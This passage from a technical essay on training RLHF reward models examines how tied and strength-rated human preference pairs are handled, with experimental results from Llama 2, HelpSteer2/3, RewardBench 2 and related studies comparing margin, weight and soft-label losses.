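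Faint impressions are plausible when the annotator notices a difference but hardly cares about it, such as a slightly clearer explanation. Other pairs have little difference to notice. In an example Liu, Ge and Zhu take from Anthropic's data, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running interests the user, and the other asks what kind of program the user wants. The average gap for this pair across the ten reward models was 0.0027.

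When annotators have no reason to prefer either response, they may choose out of habit. Suppose two responses are equally good, a third of annotators would call them a tie, and the rest split evenly. If everyone who has to break a tie picks the longer response, it wins two thirds of the time, which gives a fitted gap of log 2, or 0.69. Dropping or splitting the ties would give a gap of 0. Random guesses cancel out over many pairs, but a habit biases the results in the same direction each time, and a network can easily detect length. Reinforcement learning would then reward the policy for writing more.

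Developers could check whether forced choices contain real signal by asking annotators twice. In a procedure that Liu, Ge and Zhu use to set up their analysis, annotators first choose from three options, and those who declare a tie must then name a preference. If different annotators give the same second answer more often than chance, and length doesn't explain the agreement, the forced choices contain real signal. Chen and colleagues' swap test found little signal in their tied summaries, but a model had identified those ties, so the test is weaker evidence about ties that people declare.

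### What developers do with ties

Early work handled ties in a way close to what the calculations support. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or a video game. People could prefer one clip, call the two equally good or say that they couldn't compare them. The researchers gave equally good pairs a half-and-half label and left incomparable pairs out of the dataset. They also trained on simulated judgements, in which ties were common because many game clips contain no reward. They noted that ties still gave the reward model significant information, as long as there weren't too many.

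*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an OpenAI language model that answers questions with the help of a web browser. Annotators could call two answers "equally good", and the researchers treated these ties as "soft 50% labels". Each comparison took about ten minutes because annotators checked every claim against its references, so dropping a tie would have wasted that work. The researchers also counted ties as half a win when they evaluated the finished system.

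Later developers have more often removed close pairs. Meta trained its Llama 3 reward model on all its preference data "after filtering out samples with similar responses", according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Meta's annotators chose from four levels of preference. As Liu, Pan and colleagues describe it, Meta kept only the pairs rated at the two strongest levels and treated those levels as the same.

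Discarding weak preferences has the same effect as raising the threshold for a tie and then dropping the ties. If the discarded levels cover every perceived gap smaller than log 5, then under the Rao-Kupper model a true gap of 1 is estimated as 1.64.

Chen and colleagues quote the developers of Alibaba's Qwen2 as saying that they sampled several responses and kept only the ones a reward model scored highest and lowest. The best and worst of several responses are seldom close, so this method mostly avoids close pairs without asking annotators to identify them.

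Software also encourages dropping ties. The reward model trainer in TRL, an open-source library for training language models, takes a chosen and a rejected response for every pair. An example in its documentation filters the ties out of a public dataset of chatbot arena votes before converting it to this format.

The amount of data that such a filter removes varies widely. In the earlier examples, the tie rate was about 0.5% with a language model as annotator, 18.7% in arena votes, and probably more than half in human judgements of video motion. The tie rate therefore depends as much on the task, the annotator and the wording of the question as on the responses.

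Recent reports handle ties differently. *SoliReward* used half-and-half labels, while *Reward Lightning* chose a Rao-Kupper loss because the ordinary loss often produces sizeable gaps between the scores of tied responses. *RENEW* (2026), which trains models to predict how an environment will change, drops ties by default. The largest developers disclose less. *Decoding Alignment* finds that the Llama 4 documentation mentions only classifiers that help select high-quality prompts and responses, and gives no detail on preference data.

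### Experiments on dropping and keeping ties

The most direct comparison comes from *RENEW*, though its models predict environments instead of scoring responses. A program compared pairs of predictions and recorded a tie when both had exactly the same error. The researchers trained a simple baseline and their own method on 10,000 labels in three puzzle environments, either leaving out the ties or giving them labels split evenly between the two predictions. The table shows the final prediction error averaged over five runs, where lower is better.

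| Environment | Method | Ties dropped | Ties split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Baseline | 0.023 | 0.021 |
| Maze | *RENEW* | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Sliding puzzle | Baseline | 1.26 | 1.27 |
| Sliding puzzle | *RENEW* | 1.32 | 1.27 |
| Sokoban | Baseline | 0.115 | 0.086 |
| Sokoban | *RENEW* | 0.078 | 0.085 |

Most differences are within the confidence intervals, and neither treatment is consistently better. A program judged the exact ties without guesswork or habit, so these results may not apply to human annotators.

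Liu, Pan and colleagues tested the effect of replacing decisive comparisons with ties. They kept the total at 32,768 pairs and varied the share of ties, which had half-and-half labels. Besides accuracy, they measured the loss against the large reward model's estimated probabilities. This loss is 0.693 for a model that gives every pair even odds.

| Share of ties | Llama 3.2 1B: loss | Llama 3.2 1B: RewardBench | Gemma 2 2B: loss | Gemma 2 2B: RewardBench |
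|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.04 | 76.6% | 6.48 | 83.2% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 76.7% | 0.60 | 84.9% |
| 50% | 0.42 | 75.5% | 0.58 | 82.8% |
| 75% | 0.53 | 77.5% | 0.61 | 82.4% |
| 100% | 0.69 | 44.2% | 0.69 | 49.3% |

When trained without ties, both models ordered responses well but were so overconfident that predicting even odds for every pair would have given a lower loss. Making ties a quarter of the training data removed most of this overconfidence. RewardBench accuracy hardly changed until every pair was a tie, when the models learned to give all responses the same score.

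These results fit the earlier calculations, in that ties give a lot of information about the size of a gap and little about its direction. They also suggest that a developer who only needs the order of responses, as in best-of-N sampling, loses little by dropping ties. Liu, Pan and colleagues argue that reward models don't need a tie model such as Rao-Kupper, because they only have to capture the general trend of people's preferences, and half-and-half labels do that without an extra parameter to tune.

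### The Ties subset of RewardBench 2

The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model gives equally good responses similar scores. Ordinary accuracy tests can't measure this because every test pair has a winner. Malik and colleagues wrote the subset's 102 prompts by hand with help from AI models.

The score combines two checks: correct answers must outscore wrong ones, and the gap must be larger than the spread among the correct answers. A reward model passes both if it scores the rainbow colours "red" and "green" at 3.0 and 2.8 and the wrong answer "brown" at 1.0. If the scores are 9, 2 and 1, the order is still right, but the model fails the second check because "red" and "green" are 7 points apart while "green" is only 1 point above "brown".

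Both checks compare scores within a single prompt, so neither the zero point nor the unit of the scale affects the result. The second check matters most for reinforcement learning. With a KL penalty of weight 1, a gap of 7 multiplies the ideal policy's odds of answering "red" rather than "green" by about 1,100. The policy would lose almost all its variety without becoming more correct.

The table shows how some of the leading reward models of mid-2025 did on the Ties subset and on RewardBench 2 as a whole.

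| Reward model | Ties | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit, Llama 3.1 70B | 90.6 | 80.5 |
| Malik and colleagues' own model, Llama 3.1 70B | 88.3 | 76.1 |
| Claude Opus 4, as a judge | 83.7 | 76.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 4B | 67.4 | 75.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as a judge | 67.2 | 75.4 |

The model with the highest overall score was well behind the leaders on ties, and models with almost the same overall score differed by more than 20 points on ties.

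Malik and colleagues trained their own models with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on pairs with a chosen and a rejected response, so a score of 88.3 shows that a reward model can do well on this test without any tied labels. Scores also depended heavily on the starting model and the mix of training data. The best reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 62.4 when trained on one dataset, 56.0 when trained on another and 87.6 when trained on both. With the combined data, a reward model built on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 54.1, and one built on the instruction-tuned version scored 76.4.

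At the highest learning rate tested on one model, the Ties score fell from 40.3 after one pass over the data to 35.8 after two and 31.1 after three. At a lower rate, it rose from 51.7 to 56.1 and then 58.2. The fall at the high rate would make sense if repeated passes push gaps towards extremes, but scores on most other subsets fell too. With only 102 prompts in the Ties subset, differences of a few points may be due to chance.

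A high Ties score has yet to prove useful downstream. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found that performance in best-of-16 sampling had a correlation of 0.87 with the overall benchmark score, but a weaker one with the Ties score. They note that none of the downstream tests measured the skill the Ties subset is meant to capture. Best-of-N sampling would be a poor test of that skill because picking any correct answer counts as a success.

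Some later work leaves out the Ties subset. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which develops written evaluation guidelines for AI judges, excluded it because it didn't fit the evaluation setting, leaving 1,763 of the benchmark's 1,865 cases. Averages that exclude the subset aren't directly comparable with those that include it.

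## What annotators report when they rate the strength of a preference

A choice between two responses doesn't record how much better the chosen one is, so many developers also ask for a strength rating. Annotators can mean at least three different things by this rating.

### Formats

Formats differ in how many levels they offer and whether they allow a tie:

- Meta's annotators for Llama 2 chose a response and then called it significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/ unsure".
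- Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, used a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. A seventh option, "neither response is valid", covered pairs too bad for a winner to mean anything. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, kept the same seven options.
- MultiPref's annotators could declare a tie, or call one response slightly or significantly better.
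- Participants in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with about 1,500 people, scored each response from 0 to 100 with a slider.
- Annotators for *HelpSteer2* (2024) rated each response separately from 1 to 5. Subtracting one rating from the other gives a strength. Zhang and colleagues treated a difference of 1 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

HelpSteer2-Preference left zero off its rating scale so that annotators had to prefer one response. Zeros still appear in the final labels because it averaged three ratings per pair and rounded the result. Ratings of −1, −1 and 1, for example, average −0.33, which rounds to 0. About 22% of pairs were labeled 0. These labels mean that annotators slightly preferred different responses, not that any of them declared a tie. The pairs were dropped before training.

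### Three meanings of strength

A rating may express the size of the quality difference, the annotator's confidence in the choice, or the share of people who would make the same choice. These often go together, but they don't have to:

| Pair | Size of the difference | Annotator's confidence | Share who would agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two biographies of Marie Curie, identical except that one gets her birth year wrong by a year | Small | High, after looking it up | Nearly everyone |
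| Two long proofs, one with a fatal gap that few readers can find | Large | Low | About half |
| A recipe as a nonsense poem, in two very different styles | Large to each reader | High | About half |
| Two explanations, one slightly clearer | Small | Low | A little over half |

An annotator could call the corrected biography "slightly better" because the error hardly matters, or "significantly better" because the annotator is certain that it is better. Llama 2's lowest level covers both "negligibly better", which describes the size of the difference, and "unsure", which describes the annotator's confidence, so the biographies and the proofs could both receive that rating.

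The Bradley-Terry gap measures only one of the three, the share of annotators who would agree, so it is large for the biographies and near 0 for the proofs and the poems.

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, make the relation to size explicit. They suppose that people judge some prompts more erratically than others, and write the probability of preferring the first response as

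σ((r₁ − r₂) / q),

where r₁ and r₂ are the true rewards and q is the amount of noise for that prompt. A difference of 1 with q = 1 and a difference of 4 with q = 4 both give 0.73. Choices alone reveal only the ratio, so no number of them can separate a small difference that people judge steadily from a large one that they judge erratically.

Strength ratings might separate the size of a difference from the annotator's uncertainty, if annotators rate size in fixed units. But annotators might equally rate a difference relative to their own uncertainty, and then the ratings add less information. Khorasani and colleagues derive a different training objective from each reading, but they couldn't determine from HelpSteer3's labels which reading is right.

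Zhang and colleagues found strongly opposed preferences in MultiPref. They also found that, before any filtering, annotators had significant preferences for opposite responses in 15% of HelpSteer2's pairs. Averaging such ratings gives a strength near 0, which none of those annotators reported.

### How reliable the ratings are

Meta's Llama 2 results are good evidence that the levels carry information. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and measured how often each gave the higher score to the response the annotator had chosen.

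| Reward model and test set | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model, safety test | 89.9% | 73.2% | 63.8% | 54.5% |
| Helpfulness model, helpfulness test | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% |
| Safety model, safety test | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% |
| Safety model, helpfulness test | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% |

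In all four rows, accuracy falls with each lower level of preference, and at the lowest it is barely above chance. Meta's annotators also agreed with one another more often on the more distinct pairs. In log odds, the top row is about 2.2, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2, so the levels don't look evenly spaced. The step from "better" to "significantly better" is larger than the two steps below it combined. But these accuracies reflect both annotator disagreement and the models' own mistakes, and Meta had trained the models to score pairs further apart at higher levels, which may explain part of the pattern.

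Agreement on the ratings themselves looks moderate before researchers filter the data and excellent afterward. The usual measure is quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalizes disagreements by the square of the distance between two ratings. For the raw ratings in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, kappa was 0.489. The team then kept the three ratings closest together for each pair and removed the 10% of pairs where even those three spanned more than two points. This raised kappa to 0.843, and removing the zeros raised it to 0.878. The larger *HelpSteer3-Preference*, filtered in much the same way, reached 0.890.

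The filter alone can produce figures this high. If three annotators choose among the six strengths at random, about 28% of pairs pass the filter, and kappa on those pairs is 0.83, or 0.76 if −1 and 1 count as one step apart instead of two. With five annotators choosing at random, every pair passes, because at least three must favour the same response and the three levels on each side span only two points.

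Real annotators did far better than this, since the raw kappa was well above 0 and few pairs failed. But the raw figure is what shows how well people agree on strength. Zhang and colleagues found even lower values in other unfiltered data, with 0.389 for preferences derived from HelpSteer2's separate ratings and 0.268 for MultiPref. Jha (2026) reports in *Whose Gold?* that two experts judging the same MultiPref pair gave different labels 50.1% of the time.

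Khorasani and colleagues measured how often annotators agreed at each level of preference strength in HelpSteer3. They set aside one annotator's rating at a time and checked whether that annotator favoured the same response as the others, in cases where the others favoured the same one.

| Average strength of the remaining ratings | Held-out annotator agreed |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 100% |
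| 2.5 to 3 | 100% |

The same filter guarantees both 100% figures. If two ratings average 2 or more, at least one of them is a 2 or a 3. Any rating for the other response would be at least three points away from it, so the filter would have removed the pair. The only disagreement the filter allows is one slight preference for one response and two slight preferences for the other. Llama 2's accuracies, even with all their confounds, are better evidence that higher levels mean more agreement.

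### When ratings and comparisons conflict

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) found in *Peering Through Preferences* that two responses' separate ratings often imply a different winner than a direct comparison does, though the two methods should agree. They collected ratings from 1 to 7 and separate pairwise choices, with ties allowed, for responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. People judged 500 pairs, with four annotators per pair in each format, and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged about 42,000.

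| Outcome | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The formats therefore disagreed in 59.4% of human cases and 58% of AI cases. The paper's text swaps these two figures, but they match its tables only in this order. In most of the disagreements, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. This is likely on a seven-point scale when about 80% of responses score above 4.

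Even so, the ratings and comparisons match poorly. Two unrelated sets of labels with the same proportions of wins and ties would have agreed about 33% of the time for people and 38% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Different people gave the ratings and the comparisons, so some of the human mismatch is ordinary disagreement between annotators. Such disagreement can't explain the mismatch for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which gave both sets of labels itself.

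Some of the conflict between comparisons and separate ratings arises because annotators attend to different things in each task. In one example, annotators who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated the responses separately marked the denser one down for not following the instructions.

The two formats match much better when the same people use both and researchers average the results. HelpSteer2-Preference's annotators rated each response and then compared the two. After averaging, the preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness ratings. But annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings. On a five-point scale, they can't record that one response rated 3 is slightly better than another, or that a response is better than one already rated 5.

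Newer AI judges have the same problem, mainly on close pairs. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, compared models' direct scores with their own pairwise choices on two sets of answers. The easy set had answers from six models of very different ability, and the hard set had six answers from a single model. GPT-5-Chat's scores matched its choices 77.7% of the time on the easy set and 41.5% on the hard one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's matched 68.5% and 32.5% of the time.

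*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) suggests why close pairs do so badly. GPT-4o-mini's scores for two responses differed by only 0.19 on average on a ten-point scale, yet it still picked winners when comparing them. On questions with almost equal scores, the winner often changed from one run to the next. A forced choice between two such responses is weak evidence of how strong the preference is, whether a person or a model makes it.

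### Annotators who use the scale differently

Annotators may disagree on whether the same item is "significantly better" or only "slightly better" than another. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) analysed aesthetic ratings in which annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. One annotator gave a 1 or a 5 in 10% of cases, and another did so in 81%.

Annotators' employers and instructions can affect their strength ratings as much as temperament does. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators managed by Scale AI mostly chose "better" for one response or the other, so their ratings cluster around −2 and 2. Ratings from the multilingual annotators, managed by the company Translated, cluster around 0. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI trained its annotators to give firmer judgements, but the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, so that the responses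 differed less. In either case, a reward model trained on the pooled ratings would treat the Scale AI group's preferences as stronger.

The simplest correction is a z-score, which subtracts the annotator's average from each rating and divides by the spread of their ratings. *ReasonEdit* (2026), a paper on evaluating edited images, uses percentiles instead. If only 5% of an annotator's scores are 5s, a 5 from them counts for more than a 5 from someone who gives it half the time. Averaging the percentiles across annotators and mapping them onto a bell curve gives a continuous training target. Both corrections assume that everyone saw a similar mix of responses. If one annotator happened to get the worst ones, the correction removes a real difference in quality.

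Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, fits a line for each of 1,394 PRISM participants:

rating = slope × reward model score + offset.

The slope measures how widely a person spreads their ratings, and the offset measures how generous they are. Many participants gave too few ratings to estimate their own line reliably, so Raj shrinks each estimate towards the population average. The weight on the person's own estimate is τ²/(τ² + V), where τ² is the variance of true slopes across people and V is the sampling variance of this person's estimate. If the two are equal, the result is halfway between the person's own estimated slope and the average.

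A single line for all annotators predicted new ratings with a root-mean-square error of 25.5 points out of 100. Using a separate line for each annotator reduced the error to 23.7, and pulling those lines towards the average reduced it to 23.3, an improvement of 8.58% over the single line. The correction changes the strength of a preference but not which response is preferred, because a line with a positive slope preserves order.

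Subtracting two ratings by the same person removes the offset, since it appears in both, but not the slope, so someone who uses a wider range of the scale still seems to have stronger preferences. *ResponseRank* avoids this problem by comparing an annotator's strength ratings only with that annotator's other ratings.

### Ratings today, from people and from AI judges

Strength ratings are still in use, although the public evidence is limited. HelpSteer3-Preference, released by Nvidia in 2025, contains more than 40,000 rated pairs from over 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Khorasani and colleagues' 2026 experiments on strength use that dataset and its predecessor, and Jha's 2026 analysis uses MultiPref, from 2024. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data in 2025, but this doesn't establish that those companies ask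 them to rate preference strength.

AI judges can answer on the same scale as people, but their answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. Jha had three open-weight models rate MultiPref pairs on the five-point scale used by the human annotators. Swapping the order of the responses reversed the models' preference in 24% to 45% of pairs. In a separate test on 500 pairs, one judge answered each pair twice, once in a structured format and once as a bare symbol. The two answers matched only 47.2% of the time, and nearly all the reversals went in the same direction.

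Another method averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, instead of using only its most likely score. Suppose a judge gives one response a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and gives another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.4 and 3.6. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) uses such averages on a finer scale, such as 100 points instead of 5. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the full method cut conflicts between scores and comparisons from 23.32% to 14.89%.

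The difference between two responses' average scores comes closest to measuring how much they differ in quality. Developers who want to know what share of people would agree with a preference can train the judge to predict that share, as in *Judging with Confidence* (2025). Few datasets have enough human votes per pair, so its labels came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, either ten for each of 5,000 prompts or one for each of 50,000. The judge's probabilities therefore describe how consistently Gemini chooses, and they match human agreement only if people disagree on the same pairs where Gemini's choices vary.

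## Adding strength to the loss by margin, weight or soft label

The plain Bradley-Terry loss has no place for a strength rating. To use one, developers usually assign a number to each level of the scale and put that number into the loss in one of three ways. With g as the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, they can:

- subtract a margin m from the gap: −log σ(g − m);
- multiply the loss by a weight w: −w · log σ(g);
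- replace the hard winner with a soft label t, the target probability of preferring the chosen response: −t · log σ(g) − (1 − t) · log σ(−g).

A margin of 0, a weight of 1 or a target of 1 gives the plain loss. The half-and-half label for ties is a soft label with t = 0.5.

### The push on the gap

The slope of each loss determines how hard one training step pushes the gap. Counting a push that widens the gap as positive, the three pushes are:

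- margin: 1 − σ(g − m)
- weight: w · (1 − σ(g))
- soft label: t − σ(g)

The table compares the three methods for a strong preference (margin 3, weight 3 or target 0.95) and a slight one (margin 1, weight 1 or target 0.65).

| Label and loss | Gap 0 | Gap 1 | Gap 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any strength, plain loss | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Strong, margin | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Strong, weight | 1.50 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
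| Strong, soft label | 0.45 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| Slight, margin | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Slight, weight | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Slight, soft label | 0.15 | −0.08 | −0.33 |

A margin makes the gradient fade at a larger reward gap. The gradient with respect to the gap has a magnitude of one half at a gap of 0 under the plain loss, and at a gap of m under a loss with margin m. With a margin of 3, a pair that the model already separates by 4 points still gets a gradient about 15 times as large as it would under the plain loss.

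A weight changes how much each pair counts in training without moving that point. At any given gap, a strong preference with weight 3 produces a gradient three times as large as a slight one with weight 1, as if the dataset contained three copies of it. Only the relative weights matter much, because common optimisers such as Adam largely cancel a factor shared by all pairs.

Only the soft-label loss has its minimum at a finite score gap for a single pair. With a target of t, the minimum is where σ(g) = t, at a gap of g = log(t / (1 − t)), which is 2.94 for a target of 0.95 and 0.62 for 0.65. Beyond that gap, training pulls the two scores back together. Under the margin and weight losses, as under the plain loss, the gap grows without limit if there is no opposing evidence.

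### What happens when annotators disagree

Opposing labels keep the gap finite. Suppose again that 73% of annotators choose A over B, and that everyone on both sides gives the same strength rating. Minimising each loss gives these gaps:

| Everyone's rating | Plain | Weight | Margin | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.65 | 0.28 |
| Strong | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.54 | 0.89 |

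The weight cancels because it multiplies both sides equally. The margin widens the gap because it requires a lead for whichever response each vote favours. At a KL penalty of weight 1, a gap of 3.54 would multiply the ideal policy's odds of producing A instead of B by about 34, compared with 2.7 for a gap of 1. The soft label shrinks the gap because it counts disagreement twice. A target of 0.65 already allows for 35% of people disagreeing, and the data also include the votes of annotators who disagreed. Soft labels therefore suit a single pooled judgement per pair better than separate votes.

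Adding strength to the loss can also reverse which response scores higher. Suppose 55 of 100 annotators find B slightly better, while 45 find A much better. With the plain loss, A scores 0.20 below B. With all three strength losses, A scores above B, by 0.21 with margins, 0.49 with soft labels and 0.90 with weights. Developers may want this reversal if the ratings measure how much the difference matters to each person, but it is a mistake if the 45 simply use strong words more freely.

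### Meta's experiment with two margins

Meta used the margin loss for its Llama 2 reward models. The *Llama 2* report includes an ablation (a test that changes one component at a time) on the helpfulness model. For the four levels from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure", the small margins were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the large margins were 3, 2, 1 and 0. The table gives accuracy on held-out helpfulness comparisons.

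| Loss | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small margins | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large margins | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The gains were largest on the clearest pairs, at 1.3 points with small margins and 1.6 with large ones. On the closest pairs, small margins added 0.5 points and large margins subtracted 0.2. Meta lists 14 weekly batches of annotation and held out 1,000 comparisons from each. If the helpfulness test set had about 14,000 pairs, the standard error of each average would be about 0.4 points. Testing all three models on the same pairs makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but an average gain of half a point is still small.

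Margins had a clearer effect on the scores themselves. Scores on the test set formed a single hump without a margin but began to split into a high group and a low group when one was added. The larger margin made the split more pronounced, as expected from the stretching calculation above. Meta warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a change in the reward distribution and called for more work on calibration. The ablation covered only the reward model, so it doesn't show whether the split hurt the policy.

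Meta removed the margin from its next reward model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes this to "diminishing improvements after data scaling" but gives no figures. One plausible explanation is that, with enough comparisons, a network can learn the size of the gap between two responses from how consistently people choose, so the rating adds less. Another is that strong ratings became scarcer. During the Llama 2 project, the share of "negligibly better" pairs rose sharply as the policy improved, and those pairs had a margin of 0, which gives the plain loss. Meta kept collecting the ratings for Llama 3 but used them to decide which pairs to train on.

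### Plain, margin and scaled losses on the same data

The cleanest public comparison is in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on 6,766 rated pairs. They compared the plain loss, a margin loss with margins of 1, 2 and 3, and their own scaled Bradley-Terry loss, which uses the same numbers as weights.

Because the same responses also had separate helpfulness ratings, the researchers could compare these methods with regression. A regression reward model learns to predict the rating of a single response by minimising the squared error, without using comparisons. Earlier work had compared the two approaches using different data for each. In early experiments, Bradley-Terry models performed poorly when trained on preferences converted from separate ratings, so conversion didn't solve this problem.

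| Training | RewardBench | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on five qualities | 92.4 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Plain loss | 91.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Margin loss | 91.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scaled loss | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Helpfulness regression, then plain loss | 92.7 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
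| Helpfulness regression, then margin loss | 93.0 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled loss | 93.7 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

When training started from the language model, the scaled loss beat the plain loss by 1.2 points, and the margin loss matched the plain loss because its gain on safety offset its losses on reasoning and difficult chat. When training started from the helpfulness regression model, the scaled loss was 1.0 points ahead of the plain loss and the margin loss was 0.3 points ahead.

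Wang and colleagues conclude that regression and Bradley-Terry training work about equally well if the loss makes full use of the annotation, since their best versions scored 93.0 and 92.7 respectively. The evidence for the ranking of the three Bradley-Terry losses is weaker. RewardBench has 2,985 tasks, so a score of about 92 has a standard error of at least half a point, and the comparison covers only one base model and one set of margins. Smaller margins did slightly better on average in Meta's test and might have done better here too.

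It is unclear why weights would help more than margins. Wang and colleagues point out that the margin loss assumes the gap should be at least as large as the margin, while the scaled loss does not. Weights may also help because people agree more often on strong preferences, so the extra weight shifts training towards more reliable labels. RewardBench's verified pairs also probably resemble strong preferences more than slight ones.

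Starting from the combination in the last row, Wang and colleagues took the difference in network weights between the regression model and the scaled model built on it, and moved the weights further in the same direction. They tried more than two dozen step sizes and chose 1.52 times the original change. The resulting model scored 94.1 on RewardBench, the highest of more than 140 reward models on the leaderboard on 1 October 2024, just ahead of a rival at 93.8.

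The combined training also left the scores without a fixed meaning. The regression model's outputs mostly stay between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, but the final model's scores on RewardBench responses ran from −33.5 to about 2.7. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend regression models for filtering data by an absolute standard, and Bradley-Terry models for reinforcement learning.

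### Estimating strength with an ensemble

Most preference data come with no strength rating, and several groups have used models to supply one. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on Anthropic's published preference data, with the examples in a different order each time. They took the average gap across the ten models as the strength of each preference. (Liu, Ge and Zhu drew on these averages in their analysis of forced choices.)

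For about a quarter of the pairs the average gap was negative, so on average the models scored the rejected response higher, even after training on that label. To check whether such pairs were mislabelled, the researchers had GPT-4 judge a validation set and sorted the pairs by estimated strength. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest strength, 54.4% of pairs with strength near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. GPT-4 is not a neutral judge, but 16.4% agreement is hard to explain unless many of the labels in that last group are wrong.

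The researchers then split the training data into ten equal groups by strength and trained a new reward model on each. The two weakest groups produced models that did worse than random guessing on the validation set, but flipping the labels in those groups made them useful. The next two groups gave about 50% accuracy. The other groups all produced good models, although the strongest group did not produce the best one. On that group, the training loss fell quickly to almost zero while the validation loss rose, which suggests that the model had learned superficial patterns. Soft labels prevented this, since a model can't bring the loss to zero when the target is below 1.

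The ensemble's average gap can also serve as a margin, with a different value for every pair. The printed formula puts this margin outside the logarithm, where it would be a constant with no effect on training, but the text makes clear that the intended loss is Meta's, with the margin inside. Unlike Meta's margin, this one can be negative. In one of the paper's examples, a question about how to study for a test, the average gap is −5.86. At a gap of 0, a margin of −5.86 cuts the push from 0.5 to 0.003, so a label that contradicts the ensemble's average has almost no effect. Another example is a request for a singer's home address, which the chosen response refuses. Its average gap is 9.16, so the push stays at or above half its maximum until the model scores the chosen response more than 9 points above the rejected one.

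Adding this margin to all pairs improved accuracy on the original validation set, but it didn't stop overfitting. Accuracy peaked after about 4,500 steps and then fell, as it did with the plain loss, and both models fluctuated on the pairs that GPT-4 had relabelled. The versions that also flipped or softened suspect labels were stable. Wang and colleagues recommend the margin for nearly all data, but judging by their curves, repairing wrong labels seems to have mattered more.

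Ten models trained on the same choices contain no information about preference strength beyond what is in those choices. Averaging their strength estimates reduces the noise from individual training runs and can expose labels that contradict the rest of the data, but it can't show that an annotator cared a great deal about one pair and hardly at all about another.

### Strength from AI judges and from training itself

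An AI judge can add outside information. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, had GPT-4 rate part of Anthropic's data on a four-level scale almost identical to Meta's, and used the ratings as margins. Accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.6% on pairs annotated by GPT-4 and from 60.8% to 61.7% on Anthropic's test set. These gains are about the size of Meta's.

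Qin and colleagues also proposed a margin that needs no ratings. For each batch of training pairs, they compute the model's average gap. Pairs below the average get that average as their margin, and pairs above it get the plain loss. If the average is 1, a pair with a gap of 0.5 gets a push of 0.62 instead of 0.38. They report better accuracy and win rates than with the plain loss. But every pair below the average gets the same margin, whether its responses are nearly equal, hard to compare or wrongly labelled. The method therefore widens gaps in general without measuring how strong any one preference is. It also pushes harder on suspect labels, which is the opposite of what the ensemble's negative margin does.

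Soft labels can use an AI judge's scores more directly. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, start from UltraFeedback's GPT-4 scores, which run from 1 to 10, and set the target for each pair to

t = σ(γ · d),

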